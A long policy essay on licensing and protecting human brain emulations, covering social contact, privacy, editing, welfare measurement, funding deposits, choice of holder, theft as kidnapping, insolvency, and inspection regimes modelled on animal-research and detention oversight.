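Social contact has to be scheduled by the time the emulation experiences. The United Nations' prison rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and they prohibit more than 15 consecutive days of it. If staff leave at six in the evening and return at nine the next morning, an emulation running at 50 times human speed experiences about 31 days alone. The licence could apply the 15-day limit to experienced time and set a much shorter period as the normal target. At least one of the emulation's regular contacts should have no tie to the licence holder.

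Sandberg also listed loss of privacy among the dangers, and the Gizmodo writer proposed a right to conceal one's inner mental states. A holder might extract from a saved state something the emulation has never told anyone. The holder could also secretly run a copy, question it and delete it. The standard should forbid both, along with recording in the emulation's private rooms. The emulation could agree to exceptions, such as an alarm that calls a doctor.

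An emulation needs a say over its own speed because speed determines whom it can talk to. Software brains could run a million times faster than biological ones, according to Ars Technica. At that rate, a friend's one-second pause would last more than 11 days for the emulation. The holder should start every run at a speed factor of 1, change it only with the emulation's agreement and for a stated period, and return it to 1 on request. The emulation could then refuse to be sped up or slowed down, but the holder would not have to pay for whatever speed it wanted.

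Protection from editing is the hardest duty to write. Sandberg warned that people could edit emulations at will, and the Gizmodo writer's list includes access to one's own source code and a right not to have others manipulate it. A flat prohibition would go too far, because an emulation with severe depression might want a change to its model for the same reasons a patient wants medicine. But an edited mind may approve of the edit only because of the edit. Before any change, the emulation could write down what it hopes to gain, what it would regard as damage, and whom it trusts to judge. The engineers would keep the unedited saved state and could restore it if the trusted person found damage, though this would erase everything since and the edited emulation might object. Edits should therefore be small and trials short, so that a reversal erases hours of memory rather than years.

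### Finding out whether the emulation is well

Unlike a mouse, a human emulation can describe its mood. Sandberg told Live Science that asking an emulation whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain would start to produce "philosophically relevant information". The simplest measure for a regulator is a standard questionnaire, which the donor also completes several times before the scan.

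Many donors would be dying, so the standard should compare an emulation with its donor when healthy. One widely used depression questionnaire has a maximum score of 27, and a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. Suppose a donor scored 4 when healthy and 16 in the last month of a cancer, and the emulation scores 12. The licence holder could claim an improvement on the donor's last month, although the emulation's score suggests moderate depression and is far worse than the donor's healthy score. The standard should also set a fixed score at which the emulation gets help.

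The questionnaire would also need adapting. It covers the past two weeks, but at a speed factor of 50 an emulation would experience two weeks in less than seven hours of real time. Its questions about sleep and appetite would partly measure the quality of the simulated body, so if only those two scores were bad, an engineer might need to check the simulation before a psychiatrist assessed the emulation.

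Even an honest emulation's reports from its first days can be a poor guide to what its life is like. One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues argued that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. If so, early enthusiasm is evidence that the copy is accurate but reveals little about its quality of life.

A frightened emulation may lie, so its choices can be more informative than its answers. The assessor could check how often it asks to be paused, whether it still wants visitors, and whether it takes up work when there is no penalty for refusing. A relative who knew the donor well may notice that it has stopped joking. These checks won't work if the emulation believes that the holder is studying its choices to punish it, so only the assessor should receive the records.

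Edits raise a different problem. If someone changes only what the emulation says, it will report contentment but still avoid its work whenever it can. If someone changes what it feels, its report will be true, its behaviour will match, and no welfare test will find anything wrong. The objection in that case is to the edit itself. Interviews cannot reveal such a change, so a regulator has to compare the running emulation with a registered copy of the original.

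The holder can read every simulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a patient, and might use this activity to check the emulation's welfare. Sandberg told Ars Technica that if an emulated animal's internal electrical activity did not look like the real animal's, that would suggest the simulation was not close. By analogy, researchers could record the donor's brain while the donor was in pain, at rest and enjoying a meal, and look for the same patterns in the emulation. But nobody knows which patterns amount to misery, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria even for judging whether an emulation is accurate. Reading the activity would also breach the emulation's privacy, though an alarm that only alerts a doctor when activity crosses a threshold would breach it less.

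A search in October 2026 found no study of AI systems' self-reports that extends its results to emulations, so the regulator would have to rely on methods developed for people.

### Should anyone create a mind that will probably be miserable?

Bostrom and Shulman's proposition about misery counts against creating a mind that will probably be unhappy, however glad it might be to exist. They warn "particularly" about engineered consent, so they seem to think the proposition also holds when consent is not engineered.

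The opposing view is that competent adults should judge their own lives. Patients accept years of painful treatment for a small chance of recovery, and people with serious disabilities often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. A regulator who refuses a licence because the emulation would probably be unhappy replaces the donor's judgement with its own. A donor who sees emulation as survival would see the refusal as a death sentence.

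A donor is gambling with their own happiness, as a patient does, if the emulation will be the same person, but with someone else's if it will be a new person. A regulator cannot settle which is true, but it can ask how long a bad outcome would last. If the exit options work, a miserable emulation that understands its situation can leave, so its misery lasts only as long as it prefers to stay. That weakens the case for refusing the licence. The case is much stronger if the emulation is expected to be confused as well as miserable, because it might then suffer for years without being able to ask for anything.

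*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* raises the related objection that ideas such as consent and exploitation developed among humans and other animals, and may not transfer to digital minds with a different origin. A designed mind's approval of its life might be unrelated to whether that life is good. An emulation inherits the donor's human feelings, so its opinion of its own life deserves about as much trust as the donor's did, until someone edits the emulation. The misery proposition is therefore more persuasive for designed minds than for accurate emulations.

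The proposition is about creating minds, so it is not a reason to end a miserable emulation that wants to continue. The licence holder would have to improve its conditions. The proposition does count against starting more runs from the same scan. A suffering emulation's wish to live should not authorise making copies that would also suffer.

Sandberg left open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if staff will delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. Suppose it agrees at noon and suffers all afternoon, and staff then restore the noon backup. The restored emulation remembers none of this and may volunteer again tomorrow. Although it is a competent adult, it would consent each time without learning what the afternoon was like. We respect people's judgement of their own lives on the assumption that they remember living them. The licence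 should forbid such restorations, and the emulation's welfare record should include every hour experienced in any run.

### How much money would have to be set aside?

The holder can keep its promise to care for an emulation only while it has the money to do so. Nobody knows what a human emulation would cost to run, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year at a speed factor of 1, and a fund earns 2% a year after inflation. To cover this cost forever from earnings alone, the fund needs $50,000 divided by 0.02, or $2.5 million.

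Computing has usually become cheaper, so the fund might need much less. If running costs fall by a steady percentage each year, the sum required is

first year's cost ÷ (rate of return + rate at which costs fall).

With a 20% annual fall, that is $50,000 divided by 0.22, or about $227,000. If cost rises in proportion to computation, running the emulation faster raises this figure by the same factor.

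| Annual fall in running costs | Speed factor 1 | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| 5% | $714,000 | $7.1 million | $36 million |
| 10% | $417,000 | $4.2 million | $21 million |
| 20% | $227,000 | $2.3 million | $11 million |

Ines's 100 runs, each at 10 times normal speed, would need $2.5 billion at constant prices. A funding rule would therefore limit mass copying even if the regulator did not cap the number of runs.

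When computing prices are falling, a fast emulation also costs more for each year it experiences, because it buys its computing earlier, at higher prices. At 50 times normal speed, an emulation would experience 100 years in two calendar years, at a cost of about $4.4 million in today's money. At normal speed, the same 100 years would cost about $227,000.

The low figure depends heavily on prices continuing to fall. About 91% of the $227,000 pays for the first ten years. If prices never fell, the money would run out before the end of the fifth year. If they fell by 20% a year for five years and then stopped, the running cost would stay at about $16,400 a year. The fund would have $74,000 left, enough for less than five more years. Supporting the emulation permanently from then on would cost about $820,000.

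Without a rule, the emulation would bear that risk. The custodian of the $74,000 could make the money last by spending only the 2% earnings, about $1,490 a year, which would pay for less than five weeks of experience each calendar year. Running the emulation slowly all year might not cut costs in proportion to its speed, because the whole model would still occupy the computer's memory, which Zanichelli and colleagues identify as one of the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale. It would be cheaper to run the emulation at normal speed for those weeks and pause it for the rest of the year. The emulation would feel no pain from the pauses, but its friends would age by about 44 years in what felt to it like four.

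A safer rule would require the holder to deposit the full $2.5 million and let it withdraw the surplus as prices fall. After ten years of 20% falls, the running cost would be about $5,400 a year. A fund of $268,000 could then support the emulation permanently, and the holder could take back more than $2.2 million. The holder would bear the risk, which is reasonable because it chose to start the run and made the price forecast. If the regulator accepted a small deposit and a promise to top it up, the promise would be worthless if the holder went bankrupt.

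The standard also calls for human visitors, assessors and doctors, whose time does not get cheaper as computing does. If they account for $10,000 of the annual $50,000, that part alone needs $500,000. The other $40,000 needs about $182,000, which brings the total to $682,000, three times the low figure. A regulator that considered only the cost of electricity would underfund the parts of the standard that involve company.

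Some emulations would never be able to contribute to their own upkeep. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry about a large number of emulation "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. The deposit for each run should therefore be set as if the emulation will earn nothing.

### Standards that harm the people they protect

A deposit of $2.5 million would limit emulation to the rich and to people whom a company or laboratory thinks worth the investment. Poorer donors would have to accept a company's terms, and the company would expect to recover its deposit from their emulations' work. So the rule that protects emulations from neglect could leave poorer donors with worse contracts.

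Public funding could help, but it would need a limit on copying. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a universal safety net such as a basic income would soon require regulating how digital minds reproduce. If a state paid for every emulation, a holder could start a thousand runs from one scan and the state would have to fund them all. A state could instead pay for one run per donor, at a speed factor of 1, and leave anything beyond that to private funding.

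A standard that costs little to meet does a different kind of harm, because it lets a licence holder defend a poor life as lawful. The European Union's 1999 rules on laying hens allow farmers to keep hens in "enriched" cages with 750 square centimetres of space per bird, a little more than a sheet of A4 paper. This was an improvement for many hens, but farmers can now cite the rules in answer to complaints. Bostrom and Shulman want to avoid an outcome for digital minds that resembles factory farming, and a low minimum could license such an outcome. The law could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to raise the minimum as costs fall, and by allowing emulations to complain about cruelty that the standard does not mention.

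A fixed standard might also force emulations to accept things a human adult could decline. One emulation might want to live alone for a year, while another might find a simulated stomach pointless or want to think at 100 times normal speed until it finishes a proof. Waivers would let each emulation give up the protections it doesn't want, but holders who could ask for waivers would make them a condition of getting a pleasant job or being accepted by a new holder. Similarly, employment law generally does not let workers waive the minimum wage, because employers would then hire only those who did.

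The regulator could remove most of that incentive by ensuring that the holder never profits from a waiver. If an emulation refuses visitors, the money for visits should stay in its fund. If it asks to run faster, it should do no paid work for the holder in the extra time. The emulation should request any waiver from an assessor and be able to cancel it at any moment. It should not be able to give up the contact outside the holder's control, even if it never uses that contact, because without it the emulation could not tell anyone that it wanted to cancel.

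## Who may hold an emulation?

An emulation needs a way to contact people outside because its holder controls nearly everything else it depends on. An employee of the company that holds Ines's emulation could copy its saved state onto a private drive and start a second run at home. The first run would notice nothing, so its next interview would raise no concerns. The second run would wake somewhere unfamiliar, and nobody would be looking for it.

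Sandberg wrote in 2014 that anybody with access to the system could erase an emulation or change its mental states, and that illicit copying could go undetected. Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, wrote that a person who runs a simulated world has "godlike powers" over the minds in it and a god's obligations towards them. McKenzie and colleagues remark that people who expect the emulation to be them may worry more about running on a system controlled by someone with other interests. If so, the donors most eager to be emulated have the most reason to care who holds the emulation.

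### Vulnerability and the genie

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if:

- they lack something they need in order to flourish
- they can get it only from the other person
- the other person is free to withhold it

An emulation needs computing power, gets it only from its holder, and stops if the holder switches it off. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. People are less vulnerable if they have more independent suppliers, if they need what is supplied less, or if the supplier has less freedom to refuse. Two data centres with the same owner would count as one supplier. Two rival suppliers might be better than two unconnected ones, since one may be keener to help when the other refuses.

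Adults also make themselves vulnerable to friends and lovers, but usually by choice, and they can survive without those people. Chomanski thinks an emulation is closer to a very small child, except that the child grows up. An emulation would have an adult's mind and might depend on its holder for as long as it existed.

Chomanski uses two thought experiments to test whether anyone may create such a person. In both, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to pick one frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop. It will grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but a device hidden in the child's body will let Balthasar alone change the child's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill the child instantly. In the first case, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept.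 In the second case, nearly everyone is selfish and many people enjoy causing pain. Here he thinks both the offer and the acceptance are wrong, and rules would not help, because the people enforcing them would be as cruel as Balthasar.

The child and the device are the same in both cases, so the difference is what people will do with the power. Chomanski concludes that creating emulations becomes easier to justify the more confident we can be that people won't abuse them. A licensing body, like the genie, has to ask whether the applicant is decent and what a successor would do with the same controls.

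Chomanski's verdict on the first case is open to doubt. Later in the paper he draws on republican political philosophers, who hold that people are unfree whenever someone has arbitrary power over them. On that view a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and so is Balthasar's child. If the republicans are right, checking a holder's character can never be enough. Chomanski could reply that the child would otherwise never have lived, and would probably prefer this life to none. A regulator does not have to choose between these views, because a licence can divide the controls, whereas the genie's device is indestructible and gives one person all the power.

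### Five possible holders

Nobody appears to have proposed a list of people fit to hold an emulation. The rules that might bind a possible holder come by analogy from the law of property, companies and trusts.

**A relative.** The donor can't hold the emulation after a destructive scan, and the sabotaged parachute in Egan's novel is a reason to distrust a donor who survives. Ines's sister would want Ines back, and affection is a better motive than profit, but her affection is for the Ines she remembers. If the emulation quarreled with her, she could restore a state saved on the same disk before the quarrel. If she kept the machine in a spare room, she could hide almost anything, because there would be no staff to report it.

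Ines's sister may also have inherited her house. Rothblatt (2012), in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, describes two ways the law could treat someone revived as software. A court could cancel the death certificate, on the ground that the person's higher brain functions never irreversibly stopped, or it could issue something like a birth certificate to a new person. If a court cancelled the death certificate, the emulation might ask for the house back, so a relative who has inherited would be holding someone with a competing claim to the property. Sandberg, speaking to Live Science, also asked whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property and whether inactive backups would count. When the sister dies, the emulation could pass with the rest of her estate to a nephew who never met Ines.

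**The company that made the emulation** wants income or research results. It can use trade secrets and confidentiality clauses to hide mistreatment, though more people know what happens in a data centre than in a private home. Whoever buys the company's shares gains control of the emulation, even if no files move. The licence should treat such a sale as a change of holder. It would lapse unless the regulator approved the buyer, and the emulation would have a chance to leave before the new holder took over.

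A public body, such as a health service or national laboratory, does not need to make a profit, but it wants to stay within its budget and avoid bad publicity, and both are reasons to keep an emulation quiet. It could refuse to answer questions on grounds of official secrecy. If the government both licensed holders and held emulations, it would be inspecting itself. A new government could also close or sell the laboratory.

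Writers in the republican tradition would rely on citizens to contest officials' decisions, but Chomanski doubts that voters, most of whom know little about even basic policy, would investigate how emulations were treated. Bostrom and Shulman point out that giving emulations the vote would also be difficult, because democracies could not keep one vote per person if anyone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause.

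A trustee could hold the emulation. In trust law, a trustee owns property but must manage it for somebody else, keep it separate from their own, and take no profit beyond an agreed fee. A court can replace a trustee who dies or resigns. Trustees want to earn their fee and avoid lawsuits, so they might refuse a repair or move that carried a small risk. They could also hide neglect as long as nobody read the accounts.

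The full deposit of $2.5 million covers an emulation's hardware only if the whole 2% return is spent on it. If the trustee takes 1% of the fund each year as a fee, the deposit has to double to $5 million. A percentage fee also gives the trustee a reason to spend little on the emulation, so a flat fee would be safer.

Somebody must also be able to take the trustee to court. Because a dog cannot sue, American states have laws that let a person named in a pet trust, or one appointed by a court, enforce it. An emulation that the law did not recognise as a person would also need someone to enforce its trust. Pet trusts end when the animal dies, but a trust for an emulation might have no natural end.

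The emulation itself could be the holder. It has the strongest interest in its own survival, and it could not be sold without its knowledge. But it might hide copies, and if it controlled its own machines, it could start further runs of itself, put them to work and delete the ones that complained. It would therefore need a licence like any other holder.

Each run would also have to be a separate owner. If Ines's 100 runs were one legal owner, any one of them could sell the machines the other 99 depended on. Rothblatt, by contrast, expects most versions of a person to remain a single legal identity, and compares those who want to separate to couples in a no-fault divorce.

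### Owning the hardware

Sandberg proposed giving emulations strict privacy protection and legal protection for, or ownership of, the hardware they run on, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". *Against Coercion* (2026), a more recent paper about AI systems, similarly proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, by a right as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity.

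An inalienable right is one that its owner cannot sell or give away. If emulations could sign over their machines, a company could offer work only to those that did. But an inalienable right would also prevent an emulation from borrowing against its hardware, and the law would have to let it trade an old machine for a better one. Owning the machine would not protect the scan either. Gizmodo reported that Sandberg's talk touched on disputes over who owns brain scans.

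*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans, since by default they would have no legal rights. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A licence could address both concerns by letting an emulation own the machine it runs on and the fund that pays for it, while limiting how many machines it may own to run copies.

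Several American states have passed or are considering laws against AI personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which seems wide enough to include an emulation. Under the bill, AI systems could not own property, lead a business or bear liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469*. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. In September a Kentucky legislator announced another such bill, as reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). If courts applied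 such laws to emulations, a holder probably could not give an emulation its own machine, and a trustee would have to own the machine for it.

A legal title does not stop anyone from copying a file. Sandberg suggested that "encrypted simulation" or tamper-resistant hardware might help. In encrypted simulation, the computer works on scrambled numbers without ever unscrambling them, so even the operator cannot read the emulation. This would protect the emulation while it is running, which dividing a key among custodians does not. But computing on scrambled data is far slower with present methods. If it made the work 1,000 times as expensive, an emulation that costs $50,000 a year to run would cost $50 million a year.

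Tamper-resistant hardware is cheaper. The processor encrypts everything that leaves the chip and is designed to keep its keys from anyone who opens the machine. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial processors of this kind, and some of their attacks require physical access, which a holder has. Neither method prevents the holder from cutting the power.

Chomanski objects more generally that ordinary people would have to write and enforce these protections, even though Sandberg's reason for wanting them is that ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations. Chomanski asks why we shouldn't assume that the people who create emulations would put them first, if we could rely on one organisation to do so.

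Chomanski is right that any guard can be corrupted, but a law can work without better people if abuse requires several of them to cooperate. Suppose that secretly copying an emulation requires help from the holder, the chip's manufacturer and a key custodian, and that each has a one in ten chance of being willing. If their decisions are independent, all three will be willing in one case in a thousand. The chance would be much higher if a government could put pressure on all three. Chomanski's own proposal also relies on ordinary people, since an agency's contract does little unless courts enforce it.

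### When copying is kidnapping

Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy involving digital minds "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Property law would handle such a case badly because it would treat the owner of the saved state as the victim. That owner would be either the company, which would collect the damages, or Ines's emulation, which would have lost only its privacy. The person held captive is the run that the thief starts, which owned nothing before the theft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering a ban on simulating any living person without their consent, but that ban would not cover Ines, who agreed to be emulated and is dead.

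Treating the theft of an emulation as kidnapping puts the emulation's welfare first. By the time police find a pirated run, it has its own memories and needs a home and a fund, so they should not return it to the company as stolen goods or delete it as an illegal copy. If thieves had made 40 runs, caring for them would require $100 million at the full deposit. The holder whose security failed could be liable for that sum and would have to insure against it, which would give insurers a reason to check the holder's security before any theft.

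Theft could also ruin the livelihood of emulations that were not themselves stolen. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may live off the intellectual property they embody. If anyone could run a pirated translator with Ines's skills, Ines's emulation could charge only a little for its own work.

### Protection agencies and a choice of citizenship

Chomanski's alternative is meant to protect emulations without relying on anyone's goodwill. He assumes that emulations can do valuable work and earn an income, and that they would spend some of it on protection, which entrepreneurs would compete to sell them. A protection agency would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations, because each is a possible customer, and an emulation that disliked its agency could switch. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete to treat them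 well in return for taxes. He calls both ideas schematic.

Competition between holders addresses a different part of Vrousalis's definition of exploitation than Sandberg's proposal does. Ownership limits a holder's freedom to withhold what an emulation needs, while competition lets the emulation get it elsewhere. Whether competition would work depends on the emulation's ability to earn money, move to another holder and pay for what it needs.

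Ines's emulation probably could not support itself by working. Suppose it makes $60,000 a year from translation and its hardware costs $50,000, which leaves enough for an agency that charges $6,000. If the price of translation falls by 20%, it makes $48,000 and cannot cover its hardware. Language models already translate cheaply, and holders could copy emulations of the best human translators until the pay barely covered the cost of running them. Bostrom and Shulman add that preserving the incentive to invest in software might require some restriction on an individual AI's ability to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies. A company that had paid for the scan could use that argument to claim a share of the emulation's earnings.

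An emulation's files can be moved in a day, but an agency cannot retrieve a customer it does not know exists. Chomanski answers that secrecy is a problem for every system, that a secret laboratory would need many staff, and that agencies might detect one from its electricity use. This is a fair answer for a whole laboratory, but electricity use would not reveal one hidden run in a data centre with thousands of lawful ones. Choosing a citizenship has a similar limit. An emulation could become a citizen of a country with excellent laws while its machine stayed in another country, where only the local police could enter the building.

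If the emulation's wages pass through the holder's accounts, the holder could stop the fee along with the wages. The donor could avoid this by paying in advance. Chomanski suggests that people could sign up with an agency before the scan if emulation preserved personal identity. Signing up before the scan does not seem to require preserved identity, because parents can buy insurance for a child who is not yet born.

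Even a working market might not stay competitive. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that customers of protection agencies would move to whichever one won its disputes, until a single agency dominated each territory. Chomanski worries about a "race to the bottom", in which countries define abuse more narrowly to attract research on animal emulations, and says he is not sure how to solve it. Merchant shipping has a similar problem. Owners can register ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands wherever the crew come from, and the sailors have no say. In Chomanski's scheme the emulation chooses its own citizenship, which is an improvement, provided that holders cannot make a particular citizenship a condition of hosting.

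An emulation that cannot earn, for example because it is damaged or paused or its skills are out of date, would attract no agency. Chomanski sees this gap for emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts. He would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, although he concedes that the plaintiffs would then profit from abuse. Companies that insured the creators might limit that temptation. By analogy, outsiders could also be allowed to sue on behalf of flawed human emulations.

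A simpler remedy would be to pay the agency's fee from the deposit. At a 2% return, a fee of $6,000 a year would require a deposit $300,000 larger. Agencies would then have a financial reason to accept every emulation, and the person named by the donor could choose an agency for an emulation too confused to choose.

### When the holder runs out of money

Suppose the company that holds Ines's emulation becomes insolvent, and its licence has no conditions about insolvency. A liquidator takes over and has a duty to raise as much as possible for the creditors. A law-abiding translation firm could make a profit of $10,000 a year from the emulation's work and might bid ten years' profit, or $100,000. A buyer who planned to start 100 runs in a country with no licensing could make $1 million a year if prices held, and so could bid $10 million. The liquidator's duty therefore favours the buyer who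 would treat the emulation worse.

The law could bind any buyer of the files to the licence conditions. That would exclude the second bidder, but it might also deter the first, since a firm will not put down the required $2.5 million deposit to earn $10,000 a year. English liquidators can disclaim property whose burdens outweigh its value. If they disclaimed the emulation, it would stop running when nobody paid for its electricity.

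The solution is for the original deposit to move with the emulation, beyond the creditors' reach, so that the new holder's running costs are already covered. The deposit must also pay for the period before the move. If the liquidation takes 18 months, running the emulation at a speed factor of 1 for that time costs $75,000.

Creditors would probably also fight over the scan. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its business, including its customers' DNA data, for $305 million to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder. Customers could ask the company to delete their data before the sale, but a paused emulation could not make such a request.

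Other holders fail in other ways.

| What fails | Who takes control | What happens to Ines's emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Its sister goes bankrupt | The official who collects her assets, unless the law exempts the machine | It is for sale, or paused until somebody decides whether it is property |
| A public laboratory loses its budget | The state keeps control | Staff pause it, perhaps for good |
| A trustee firm collapses | A court appoints a new trustee, and the firm's creditors have no claim on the trust | It keeps running, unless the firm had mixed the fund with its own money |
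| The emulation cannot pay its own bills | No creditor can take its inalienable hardware | It keeps the machine but loses the electricity |
| The company fails, but the emulation has an agency | The agency enforces its contract and moves the emulation to a host booked in advance | It loses about a day, if the agency is still solvent |

Relatives who pay monthly can also stop paying. In the 1970s, several frozen bodies thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, after families stopped paying and the cryonics society that stored the bodies ran short of money. A paused emulation in a public laboratory would be safer from decay, but the laboratory could leave it paused for a century without breaking any rule.

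The trust does best in the table. Its one weakness is that a trustee renting machines from a company that fails must find others before those machines are shut down, so the trustee should have a standby host under contract. Keeping an encrypted copy there would make the move faster, but would also give thieves a second place to steal it from.

### Few holders or many

A small number of holders is easier to police. A regulator with ten inspectors can put five in each of two data centres, but if there are 40, each inspector has to cover four. Larger holders can also afford better security. However, if only two holders are approved, an emulation that wants to leave one can move only to the other, and it has nowhere to go if that holder rejects it as troublesome.

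Having fewer holders also makes each failure harder to absorb. If one of 21 equal-sized holders fails, the others must each take on 5% more emulations, but if there are only two holders, the other must double in size at once.

British energy supply offers a precedent for handling the failure of a licence holder. When more than two dozen suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, the regulator, Ofgem, moved most of their customers to other firms without cutting off anyone's power, and recovered the cost through everyone's bills. Bulb, with about 1.6 million customers, was too large for this method, so the government kept it running for about a year until a rival took it over. An emulation licence could likewise require every holder to take a share of a failed holder's emulations. This requirement would be credible only if no holder were too large for the others to absorb.

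Existing holders would prefer that few others be allowed to hold emulations. Chomanski warns that if permission to create emulations brought money or prestige, special interests would try to capture the licensing body, as Christopher Freiman argues they would capture any system for licensing parents. A holder with one competitor could lobby for stricter entry rules to keep others out, and could truthfully describe those rules as safety measures.

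Part of the conflict disappears if the bodies that run the machines are separate from those that make the decisions. A few closely inspected data centres could supply the computing power, under a duty to serve any licensed emulation, while dozens of trustees or agencies competed to act as holder. An emulation could then dismiss its holder without its files being moved, and inspectors would still have only a few buildings to watch. A data centre's operator could still switch an emulation off, so there would have to be at least two operators with different owners, each with enough spare capacity to take over the other's emulations.

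## Who inspects, and what can inspectors see?

Inspectors could not tell by looking at a rack of processors whether the people running on it were content or in agony, even if they had only a few data centres to watch. Because someone could imprison or mistreat digital minds invisibly inside a computer, Bostrom and Shulman want some equivalent of child protection services for them, but do not say what powers it should have.

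Two existing systems help show how inspection could work. British inspectors of animal research supervise licence holders. Under a United Nations treaty, visitors to prisons and other places of detention talk to the people held there.

### Licences for the person, the project and the place

The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* describes how Britain's three kinds of animal research licence work. Researchers start under supervision, and each site must name someone responsible for compliance. At the end of 2024, Britain had 13,311 personal licences, 2,315 project licences and 134 licensed establishments.

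Separate licences let a regulator work out who is to blame. An engineer who altered the model of Ines's emulation without authority would breach their personal licence. An unapproved second run would breach the project licence, and a failure of the backup power would be the site's fault.

The unit audited 68 establishments in 2024. At that rate, it would audit each one about every two years, but it chooses sites by risk, so some get more attention. A typical audit takes one day and involves up to three inspectors. Ten of the 68 were unannounced and five were remote.

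The unit confirmed 146 breaches at 45 establishments that year, and the establishments had reported 101 of them. Another 36 emerged from the notices that project licence holders must send when an experiment exceeds, or seems likely to exceed, its permitted severity or another limit. Audits found four. The people under inspection therefore supplied the information that revealed 94% of the known breaches.

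The unit issued 177 remedies, all mild: 139 were advice from an inspector, 36 were letters of reprimand and two were notices requiring specific action. It can also suspend or revoke a licence, or refer a case for prosecution. The campaign group Animal Aid claims in *Non-compliances reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) annual report* that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal.

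Hansard's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* (2026) records MPs criticising the unit in February 2026. One said the figures could hardly describe a robust inspection system. Another complained that 8.2 full-time inspectors had to cover more than 15,000 licences. The 8.2 figure excluded four inspectors on the compliance side, which oversees the audits, so the total was about 12. In Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026), a Home Office minister pointed out that breaches had fallen from 169 the year before.

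That fall could mean that laboratories broke fewer rules or that they reported less. Counting the animals doesn't help much. Cruelty Free International's *Huge increase in reported number of animals harmed* gives 154,094 animals involved in breaches in 2023, up from 16,062 in 2022, but one case accounted for most of the increase. In 2024 a fault in one building's temperature and humidity controls involved 15,577 of the year's 22,204 animals, and five of the 15,577 suffered. A single data centre fault could likewise affect thousands of runs at once.

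Self-reporting works for accidents that staff regret. The holder usually learns of a fault first, and would report less if it expected heavy punishment for honest reports. Several of the worst British cases were accidents of this kind, where staff failed to notice that animals had no food or water. The unit's advice includes having enough staff at weekends. That advice would be urgent for a fast emulation, because an emulation running at 50 times human speed would experience the time from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday as about 129 days.

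Self-reporting fails when the holder has something to hide, so the regulator needs a source the holder does not control, such as an employee. The British unit investigates reports from whistleblowers.

Emulation licensing should closely follow one British rule. When Britain's animal research regulator suspends or revokes a licence, it must make sure that the animals do not suffer as a result. Similarly, a holder that loses its emulation licence should lose control of the run, but the computers should stay powered.

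### Interviews without witnesses

The visits to places of detention rest on the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2006), which gives the treaty's text. It created an international Subcommittee, now of 25 members, and obliges each member state to set up at least one independent national body. Both have strong powers:

- access to every place of detention, and to information on how many people each holds and how staff treat them
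- a free choice of which places to visit and whom to interview
- private interviews, with no witness except a translator
- protection for anyone who gives them information, "whether true or false"

A state may object to a visit by the Subcommittee only for urgent reasons, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder at the site, and only while those reasons last. Protecting people who give inspectors false information matters because a prisoner who could be punished for a mistake would have reason to keep quiet. An emulation has the same reason, and it is more likely to be wrong about its circumstances because it sees only what its holder's computers show it.

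The treaty lets the visitors make recommendations but gives them little power to enforce them. The Subcommittee's reports stay confidential unless the state asks for publication. By the end of 2025 it had delivered 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). If a state refuses to cooperate or improve, the Committee against Torture can at most publish the report or make a public statement.

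The Subcommittee also visits rarely. It visited eight countries in 2024, according to UN Geneva (2025). It planned eight country visits in 2025 but made four, because the United Nations was short of cash. On those four visits, its members spoke to more than 900 people at more than 100 places. The treaty has 96 member states, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*, so at four visits a year the Subcommittee would reach each state once in 24 years.

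National bodies do far more of the inspecting. *National Preventive Mechanism annual report 2024-25* (Kettle, 2025) counts 50,000 visits in the year by Britain's 21 bodies. Inspectors rated 28 of the 40 adult prisons they examined in 2025–26 as poor or not sufficiently good at keeping people safe, according to a summary by Russell Webster on his criminal justice blog. When a prison is bad enough, the chief inspector can issue an Urgent Notification, and the minister must reply publicly within 28 days. Swaleside, Woodhill and Pentonville each received one, mainly over the safety of prisoners and staff, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2025–26*.

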